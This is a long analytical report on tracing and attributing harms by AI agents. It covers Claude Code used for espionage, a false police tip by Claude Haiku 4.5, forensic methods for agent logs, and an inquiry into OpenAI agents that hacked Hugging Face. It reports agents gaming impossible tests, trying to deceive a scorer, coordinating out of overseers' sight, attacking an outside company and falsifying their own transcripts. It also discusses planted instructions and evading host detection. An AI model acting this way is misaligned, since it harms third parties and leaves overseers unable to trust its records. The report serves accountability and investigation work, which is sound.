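Anthropic itself discovered the misuse of Claude Code in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified organisations the hackers had attacked. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins among the roughly thirty targets.

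Anthropic's evidence that Claude did most of the work is fairly detailed. The logs contained thousands of requests, at peak rates of several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

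Anthropic has published much less evidence of China's involvement. It said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group (quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*), but its report gives no grounds for this. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

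The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, because groups often reuse servers to save money and effort. But outsiders can't judge it without knowing which servers overlapped. Investigators have to interpret how well the targets fit the ministry's interests, and they are prone to find the culprit they expect. The office hours and the holiday are easy to fake, but they do suggest that people supervised the agents closely enough to leave a daily routine in the logs. The unattended agents in the Hugging Face case left no such routine.

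Critics mainly objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its findings. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic left them out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no actionable intelligence. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had really sped up.

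Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations defend themselves, and secrecy can be justified because attackers learn to avoid leaving clues that have been published. But Rid and Buchanan argue that releasing more detail makes an attribution more credible and gives other experts a chance to improve it. Hugging Face's timeline, by contrast, included code and evidence from its own systems.

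Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The choice of model would also fit a false flag by another country, or a group that wanted a very good coding agent and expected to get away with using it. The last explanation requires fewer assumptions than the other two.

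In late November, without waiting for the evidence, the chairman of the US House Committee on Homeland Security and two subcommittee chairmen cited Anthropic's high-confidence assessment when they asked the company to testify, according to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Anthropic's assessment may well be right, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the public evidence that somebody used Claude for espionage.

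The host's logs let Anthropic quickly connect the attacks with particular accounts, which Hugging Face could not do by itself. Linking those accounts to a government still required the older methods, and Anthropic had fewer sources for that than an intelligence agency would because it could see only how the group used Claude.

A more careful group could make even the accounts hard to find. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that attackers can spread their work over several hosts, so that each host sees only a fragment that resembles ordinary security testing. Irregular sells security simulations to AI labs and gives no example of a campaign that escaped detection this way. Its reasoning is still sound, because the hackers Anthropic described had already split their work into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. Hosts would need to compare suspicious activity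 with each other, which they can do only if they know what to look for and are willing to share what they find.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. About two months passed before anyone recognised and reported the tip as an agent's work. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

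This case was much easier than the other two in most respects. The developer was also the operator, and nobody was trying to hide. Tracing the agent took longer than in the Hugging Face case because the tip caused no visible harm, so the police had no reason to look for its author and Anthropic received no complaint to compare with its records. If the tip had sent detectives after an innocent person, an inquiry would probably have started earlier. But an agent may do many small things before it does something serious, and investigators of a disaster may need to trace those too.

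### What made tracing possible

The Hugging Face case had advantages that another case might lack. Hugging Face noticed the attack and kept good records, OpenAI had its own records, and some details appeared in both. The two companies were already in touch, and OpenAI was willing to admit what it found. In the espionage case, the host spotted the abuse itself, without a complaint from a victim. Neither case required an agent ID or a planted signal. But without the alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to examine its agents, and Hugging Face had no quick way to ask every host whether the intruder was one of theirs.

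If a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no model host has logs for investigators to search, although the group's machines may contain a transcript. Investigators still have the evidence on the victim's side and any records held by companies whose servers the agent passed through. Hugging Face recovered the agent's logs from the outside base before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack, so such evidence does not depend on a model host.

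If the militants in the winter power failure used such a model, police could still trace them through server rentals, payments, informants and seized computers, and an intelligence agency might have intercepted calls about the plan. Much the same methods worked in Moonlight Maze, and most of them depend little on which software the attackers use. The methods work less well against one careful person who tells nobody, pays untraceably and lets the agent find its own servers.

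None of the three cases shows how often investigators would succeed without a host. Real attacks with self-run agents could provide evidence if independent evidence later confirmed who was responsible, such as a detailed confession or a seized computer containing the model and its logs. Counting solved cases would not be enough, because failures attract less attention and investigators may never learn what kind of model an unknown attacker used. Researchers would also need to know how many serious attacks remained unsolved, and whether agents were more common in those than in the solved ones.

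A controlled exercise would give a cleaner comparison. Several teams could attack copies of the same test network, some by hand and some with agents running on their own machines. Investigators would try to identify each team without knowing which ones used agents. The organisers would count correct identifications, false accusations and cases with no answer, and measure how long each took. If investigators identified the teams using agents about as well as the others, that would suggest existing methods are enough. If they did much worse, the case for preparing in advance would be stronger, but agent IDs would be a poor remedy because attackers who run their own agents could refuse to use them. It would make more sense to require server companies to keep better records, or to stop unidentified agents from reaching dangerous equipment. The exercise would leave out informants and wiretaps,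 so it would probably underestimate what a government could learn after 60 deaths.

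## Can records show whether the agent or a person decided?

Tracing an agent to its operator does not show whose idea the harm was. The operator may have ordered the harmful act, given a vague instruction that the agent misread, or asked for something harmless. Which of these happened can determine whether a prosecutor could charge someone with murder or only with carelessness. Much of the evidence is on the computer that ran the agent, which investigators may not be able to obtain.

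### Examining the agent's computer

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. It can send emails, run commands and carry out scheduled tasks unattended. The researchers installed it on a virtual computer, performed one action at a time and copied the disk after each. By comparing successive copies, they could see which files each action had changed.

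They divide an investigation into five phases:

1. **Characterise the agent.** Investigators find out which model, tools, permissions and standing instructions it had. Old backups of the settings file show roughly what applied on a given day.
2. **Reconstruct what it knew.** The agent's notes change over time, so the same request can lead to different acts in different weeks.
3. **Trace its conversations.** This covers who wrote to the agent, when, and how much of its activity that person could see.
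4. **Reconstruct its actions.** Investigators match each command with its result, and list scheduled tasks and any work the agent passed to sub-agents.
5. **Attribute the actions.** They trace each important action back to a person's message, a stored note, a schedule or the agent's own earlier reasoning.

The first four phases recover evidence, and the fifth interprets it.

OpenClaw's records could mislead an investigator. With some models, OpenClaw shows its owner only the final answer, so an owner could truthfully deny having seen what the agent did even though the full transcript was on their disk. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript can label the agent's request as a user's message, so someone who read only that file might blame a person for the agent's order. OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, but it keeps deleted conversations on the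 disk under new names. If a command appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have altered the transcript.

Other agents may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with earlier research on AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running groups of agents. Investigators in that research had recovered no structured record of the agents' commands. Gruber and Hilgert's study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and they generated all the activity themselves.

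### Four classes of action

In the last phase, investigators place each action in one of four classes. In the winter power failure, suppose that the maintenance firm's agent opened a breaker:

| Class | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | An engineer told the agent to open that breaker |
| Inferred from an unclear instruction | An engineer told it to reduce the load on the line |
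| Started by the agent | An engineer asked only for a report on the line |
| Indeterminate | The transcript for that hour is missing |

The classes describe how a request led to an act but do not determine who is responsible. The engineer who asked only for a report may still have been careless to give the agent control of a breaker. A scheduled task can look like the agent's own initiative because no message came just before it, even though a person may have set the schedule months earlier.

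The classes also don't clearly cover instructions from outsiders. If a hijacker planted a message telling the agent to open the breaker, the idea came from neither the engineer nor the agent. Investigators should therefore record where each instruction came from as well as how closely the agent followed it.

### What re-running the agent can show

Giving the agent the same instructions again is an unreliable check because it may act differently each time. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically from one run to the next, even when they fixed everything they could control. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically.

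They give three reasons why an agent may act differently when it is run again. A language model chooses its output partly at random. The text it receives includes notes and files that may differ slightly between runs. Websites and other outside services may also respond differently. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same, so investigators can rely on those more.

Re-runs can still provide useful evidence. OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text that the model received, so investigators may not know whether the agent had read the hijacker's message. Suppose they run the agent 100 times with the message and 100 times without it, and it opens the breaker in 60 of the runs with the message and 20 of the runs without it. If they initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the agent had read the message, knowing that it opened the breaker raises that chance to 60/(60 + 20), or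 75 percent. That might be enough in a civil case but not for a criminal conviction. The estimate assumes that the re-runs use the same model, settings and notes that the agent had at the time.

Even with every input, investigators could not prove why the agent opened the breaker on the night of the blackout. They could re-run the agent to measure how often it opens the breaker under given conditions, but it might do so because of the planted message in one run and because it misread the engineer in another.

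### Why written reasoning is not testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Gruber and Hilgert warn that an operator's computer may hold only part of it. The companies behind Claude and Gemini, for example, return summaries instead of the full text.

The full text can also look complete while omitting something decisive to the model's decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time. That model is now old and the questions were artificial, but the experiment shows that such omissions can happen.

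A lawyer also cannot usefully cross-examine the agent, because a new run of the model does not remember the event as a human witness might. It can only produce a plausible account from the records it is given. If an agent wrote "nobody told me to do this", that might be accurate, or the operator might have told the agent to write it.

Written reasoning is more convincing when independent records support it. If an agent wrote that it would look for a password in a particular file, and records on the victim's server show that the agent opened that file a second later, the reasoning probably reflects what the agent was doing.

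### The METR and Redwood investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether investigators can work out who decided what. After Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine of its researchers. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

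OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible in an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

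Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They then spent days trying to learn about this scorer or deceive it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

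### What the agents wanted

To study motive, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
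| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it classified about 60 as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues reached the same view, which is plausible because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

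The evidence that the agents chose the attack themselves is stronger. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, although it had found the credentials that started the attack. A search of all the transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

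In Gruber and Hilgert's terms, the agents as a group started the attack. Individual agents are harder to classify, because a quarter of those in the sample had received assignments from other agents. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated these assignments as legitimate instructions.

People had made important decisions too. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage. OpenAI paused several tests while it dealt with a flaw that had let agents gain administrator access. It switched to a fresh copy of the store and, on 7 July, approved a restart. Nothing suggests that the staff who approved it wanted an attack. Whether they were careless depends on what they knew about the agents' earlier behaviour. Their messages and meeting notes would be better evidence of that than the agents' transcripts.

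### False and missing entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, the agents had falsified small parts, so the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents wrote that they were trying to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

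The agents tampered with the record of their actions but made no apparent attempt to alter their written reasoning, which often described the tampering openly. That helped the investigators, but agents that expected people to read their reasoning might be less open. In these transcripts, an agent's explanation of its commands was sometimes more reliable than the record of them, though investigators would normally trust the record more. This is a good reason to keep tamper-evident records where the agents cannot access them.

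Some of the record was also missing. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, in some cases because an agent's computing environment had reset. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

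OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They received nearly 1,200 on the third visit, including some they already had, but only after pointing out gaps. On that visit they also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, as Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote. An agent with that name had coordinated much of the work. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the report might have been badly wrong about how the agents organised themselves.

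### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, most of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Investigators would need to answer the last two questions to judge how far OpenAI was at fault.

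The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the agents would still have attacked with different instructions or without the impossible tasks.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it, but outsiders cannot check this.

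The investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made mistakes they did not notice for some time, and that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) says Greenblatt later described the model's analysis as often wrong or overconfident. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, though it might have had some of the same faults.

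These limits affect the ranking of the agents' motives more than the finding that they attacked on their own initiative. The instructions, the agents' messages and Hugging Face's own records all support that finding, while the ranking depends much more on one model's reading of the agents' reasoning.

### Should investigators have legal powers?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the situation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have only days to read the records. An earlier commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that the public knew about such incidents only because the companies had disclosed them. In September, a congressman complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) that OpenAI had not released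 the logs he had requested.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena's proposal, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, includes limits to protect companies. Only clearly defined events would trigger an investigation, the investigation could not extend beyond the incident, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

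The NTSB also relies on aircraft manufacturers, whose engineers can take part in its investigations, but the manufacturers cannot set the scope or edit the findings. In the METR and Redwood investigation, OpenAI's control over the scope and the published text was therefore a more serious problem than the close collaboration, which was not in itself a flaw. US law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be candid. A similar body for AI could establish what happened and why, but courts would still have to decide who is legally responsible.

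Wijk and colleagues defend the voluntary approach. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked, and that early access for outsiders sets a valuable precedent. They were also on site nine days after OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced decisions in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

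That answer is unusually frank, but it supports the critics' case, because an investigator with legal powers would not need to worry about being invited back. Voluntary access makes sense while no such investigator exists, and it might remain the quickest way to get technical experts on site.

Before the investigation, METR proposed that outside researchers be allowed to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. METR got interviews and most of the transcripts, but no access to the main model or the training data.

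American politicians have proposed some of the missing powers. A bipartisan bill described by the Office of Rep. Lieu would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, which would let investigators run the model again. Another bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The department's earlier Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups has also asked the Trump administration to open its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack with independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

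Companies have since given outside evaluators more regular access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could begin an investigation sooner. But these arrangements depend on the company's consent and would not help with a militant group that runs its own agent.

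### What would settle the question?

In the Hugging Face case, investigators would need the main model, its training records and messages from the staff who ran the test. They could rerun the test without the impossible tasks, or with clearer limits on what the model could attack. If the attacks stopped, the test's design would look like an important cause. If they continued under many different instructions, training would be a more likely explanation. The staff messages could show whether anyone had recognised the danger before the restart on 7 July.

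A blind trial could show how reliable such investigations are. Researchers would prepare several hundred agent runs that ended in the same harmful act. In some, a person would have ordered the act, perhaps in a message they later deleted. In others, the person would have given an unclear instruction, an outsider would have planted an instruction, or the agent would have acted on its own. Investigators would receive only the records and have to say which of these had happened, or that they could not tell.

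Half of the investigators could work without the agents' written reasoning, to test whether reading it helps or misleads investigators. The most important result would be how often investigators confidently blamed the agent when a person had given the order. If they did so often, a court should give little weight to a transcript that seems to clear the operator.

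## How to test a claim that an AI was responsible

After a disaster, people will probably blame or clear an AI before anyone has read a transcript. Some of them will benefit from being believed, so investigators need ways to check these claims without relying on the honesty of the people making them.

### Who gains from blaming an AI or clearing one

An operator whose carelessness caused a harm can claim that the agent acted by itself. California's AB 316 bars that defence in lawsuits there, but the claim may still persuade the public or a court elsewhere. A state that ordered an attack may avoid retaliation by passing it off as the work of a runaway agent. That would be a false flag like the forged North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer, except that no rival country would have a reason to deny it. A company that sells protection against AI attacks can also sell more if customers think such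 attacks are common.

Other people gain from denying that an AI was involved. A developer could face lawsuits and tighter regulation, and officials who have just introduced an AI system may not want to admit that it failed. A militant group that wants credit for an attack would also object to the idea that its software chose the target.

Political interests can distort a government's first statement. In March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government, which had supported the unpopular war in Iraq, blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. ETA denied it, and investigators established that jihadists had planted the bombs.

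A statement from someone with a motive to lie needs other evidence to support it, though it may still be true. A statement that hurts whoever makes it deserves more weight, as OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack did.

### When terrorist groups claim attacks

Militant groups have claimed and denied attacks for decades, so there is some evidence on how far to trust them. Abrahms and Conrad (2016) note in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* that groups claim only a small portion of their attacks and that their leaders generally deny their operatives were involved. According to American University (2014), the share of attacks that were claimed fell from 61 percent in the 1970s to 12.4 percent between 1998 and 2011. Kearns (2021) found in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?* that authorities or others attribute about half of unclaimed attacks to a specific group. So if nobody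 had claimed the winter power failure, that would be poor evidence that an agent had acted alone.

More capable groups are generally more willing to claim attacks, according to an analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026). Groups are also more likely to claim an attack when they want publicity, expect little retaliation, or have attacked a state institution instead of civilians. A group that claims to have killed 60 people in their homes departs from that pattern. It may value the publicity more than it fears the response, or it may be claiming an attack it didn't carry out because it is confident that nobody can disprove the claim.

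American University's researchers describe four lies that groups tell about attacks. Each could have a version that involves an AI agent:

| What a terrorist group does | A version with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Claims an attack it did not carry out | Militants say their agent caused a blackout that was really due to a faulty relay |
| Carries out an attack and blames a rival | A state cuts the power and publishes a confession from a "runaway" agent |
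| Blames a rival for an attack it did not carry out itself | A company blames a competitor's agent for an unexplained outage |
| Carries out an attack and says nothing | An operator deletes the transcript and keeps quiet |

Islamic State seems to make fairly few false claims of responsibility. ITIC, an Israeli research centre, judged in *Analysis of ISIS's Claims of Responsibility for Terrorist Attacks Carried Out Abroad* that the group's operatives, or people it had inspired, carried out most of the attacks it claimed. One exception was a shooting and stabbing attack in Jerusalem in June 2017, which ITIC thought the group had claimed falsely because it was under severe pressure and wanted a success in a symbolic place. But "inspired" covers attackers who may have had no contact with the group, so even an accurate claim may be weak evidence of who gave the orders. In a wider set of attacks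 from the late 1990s to 2004, researchers could confirm only about half of the claims, though the rest were not necessarily false.

Groups usually claim responsibility through official spokespeople, and a group that has told the truth before has a reputation to lose. Some have also authenticated their messages. When the Provisional IRA telephoned bomb warnings to newspapers and broadcasters, its callers gave code words that the police recognised, which helped separate real warnings from hoaxes.

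This research applies less well to statements by an AI agent. An agent usually has no recognised spokesperson and no past claims to compare with a new one. It can also produce a false confession without a motive, for example because someone asked it a leading question. And one person could use agents to publish thousands of contradictory claims at almost no cost. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) warns that machine-generated false signals and hallucinations are making attribution more difficult.

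### Four tests for a claim

Investigators can check whether a claim includes details that only a participant would know. Detectives often keep some details of a crime out of the news for this reason. In the power failure, investigators might withhold the order in which the breakers opened. If a message gave the right order, its sender must have had access to the attack or to records of it. Those with access would include the agent and its operator, but also the power company's engineers and anyone who had since stolen the records.

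A verifiable signature can tie a message to an account or a key. Shambaugh, a software developer, used a simple version in February 2026 after an unknown person's AI agent published an attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An impostor could send him a key but could not post it from the agent's account.

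A digital signature does the same job mathematically. The sender signs the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Investigators must have known before the attack that the public key belonged to the agent, since otherwise an impostor could create a new pair of keys. The private key must also have stayed secret. Even then, a signature can rarely show whether the agent or its operator signed the message, because the operator can usually use any key that the agent can, and could sign a false claim that the agent acted alone.

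The claim should also fit records that its author could not have changed. If the author claims that the agent opened the first breaker at 2:14, but the grid's equipment recorded it opening at 2:09, the author is probably guessing. Investigators should prefer records from the victim, the host or an internet provider to those from the agent or its operator, especially since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

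Finally, investigators can ask whether any agent available at the time could have done what the claim describes. The answer changes quickly. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, became the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Newer models have followed, so a claim that would have been absurd about an attack in 2023 could be plausible about one in December 2026. The capability test is therefore now more useful for rejecting claims about older attacks than for confirming claims about new ones. Investigators should also check what the agent in question could reach, because even a very capable model could not have opened a breaker without a connection to the grid.

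### The power failure as a calculation

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine a claim with other evidence. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the probability that the evidence would appear if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. All the inputs below are invented.

Suppose investigators of the winter power failure initially give a 45 percent chance that a state used the agent, 35 percent that the militant group did, 15 percent that the maintenance firm's agent caused the blackout by accident, and 5 percent that an agent acted outside anyone's control. Then the message saying "I acted alone" appears.

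They estimate that an uncontrolled agent would produce such a message with probability 0.3. A state might fake one to avoid retaliation, so they give that 0.2. The militant group wants credit and gets 0.1, and the firm gets 0.05. The calculation is:

- State: 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09
- Militant group: 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035
- Operator's accident: 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075
- Uncontrolled agent: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015

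These add up to 0.1475. The new chance of an uncontrolled agent is 0.015/0.1475, or about 10 percent.

Next, someone publishes an extract from the agent's log in which no person orders the attack, and the host confirms that the extract matches its private records. Investigators think this evidence would be likely with an uncontrolled agent, fairly likely after an accident, and very unlikely if a state or militant group had ordered the attack, since both would normally avoid leaving a record with a host that could reveal their involvement.

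| Explanation | Starting chance | Probability of the message | Chance after the message | Probability of the matching log | Chance after the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 45% | 0.2 | 61% | 0.02 | 13% |
| Militant group | 35% | 0.1 | 24% | 0.02 | 5% |
| Operator's accident | 15% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.3 | 16% |
| Uncontrolled agent | 5% | 0.3 | 10% | 0.6 | 65% |

(The last column adds up to 99 percent because of rounding.)

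The confession doubled the probability that an uncontrolled agent was responsible, but it also raised the probability that a state was. To choose between the two explanations, an investigator should compare how probable the evidence is under each. The confession was only 1.5 times as probable if an uncontrolled agent was responsible as if a state was, whereas the matching log was 30 times as probable. An investigator should therefore give much less weight to a claim that anyone can easily write than to a record that would be hard to fake.

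The result depends on the inputs. The 0.05 for the firm is arguably too low, because a firm that had accidentally caused 60 deaths would have a strong reason to fake the message. If investigators raised that figure to 0.2 and changed nothing else, an accident and an uncontrolled agent would be equally likely, at 44 percent each.

The calculation also treats the message and the log as independent evidence, although the same people could have prepared both. A state with a spy at the host might be able to plant matching entries in the host's records. If investigators raised the probability of finding a matching log if a state was in control from 0.02 to 0.3, state control would again be the leading explanation, at 69 percent, and the probability of an uncontrolled agent would fall to 23 percent. They would therefore need to find out who had access to the records before relying on the match.

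### Two claims about AI ransomware

In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, PromptLock sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote new attack scripts while the program ran.

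PromptLock was a research prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues built it to study whether language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. While testing it, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work, and ESET found it there.

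The researchers' claim to have written PromptLock was easy to believe because they had a detailed paper about a program that closely resembled ESET's samples. They also had less to gain from a false claim than a criminal gang would. In September, ESET (2025) added their account to its announcement and said it supported ESET's belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET kept the description "first known case of AI-powered ransomware", which is defensible as a description of how the program worked, but a reader could easily take it to mean that criminals had used it on someone. Nobody had identified a victim or produced a record of a real attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the program did not work outside the laboratory.

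A much larger claim came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published by MIT's Sloan business school in April 2025. Its subtitle described 80 percent of ransomware attacks as "AI-driven". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The school withdrew the paper after security experts criticized it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, which gives the exact figure as 80.83 percent.

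The precision was misleading because, as Techzine reported, it was unclear how the authors had established that attackers used AI at all. Critics also noticed that the paper included malware projects that had been inactive for years. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, cited the records of companies that investigate break-ins. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that attackers still mostly got in by familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment.

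Beaumont's evidence is better than the paper's, but it concerns how attackers got in, so it doesn't rule out the use of AI later in an attack. SecurityWeek reported that some criminals were already using AI for encryption and extortion. The main problem is deciding which attacks to count as AI-driven. If a gang uses a chatbot only to write one email for one of its 100 attacks, a study that labels the gang an AI user could count all 100 as AI-driven, although at most one depended on AI.

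### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, presented itself as a place where AI agents talked to each other and humans could only watch. The security firm Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled its approximately 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of 88 each. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), a Wiz researcher wrote that the platform had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script".

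*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article which reports that people wrote many of the Moltbook posts that attracted the most attention. Cobus Greyling, an executive quoted in the article, goes too far when he says that nothing happened there without explicit human direction, because someone who sets up an agent and tells it how to behave does not necessarily choose what it posts a week later. But outsiders could not tell which posts were written by people and which by agents, so an alarming statement on Moltbook was poor evidence of what AI agents intended.

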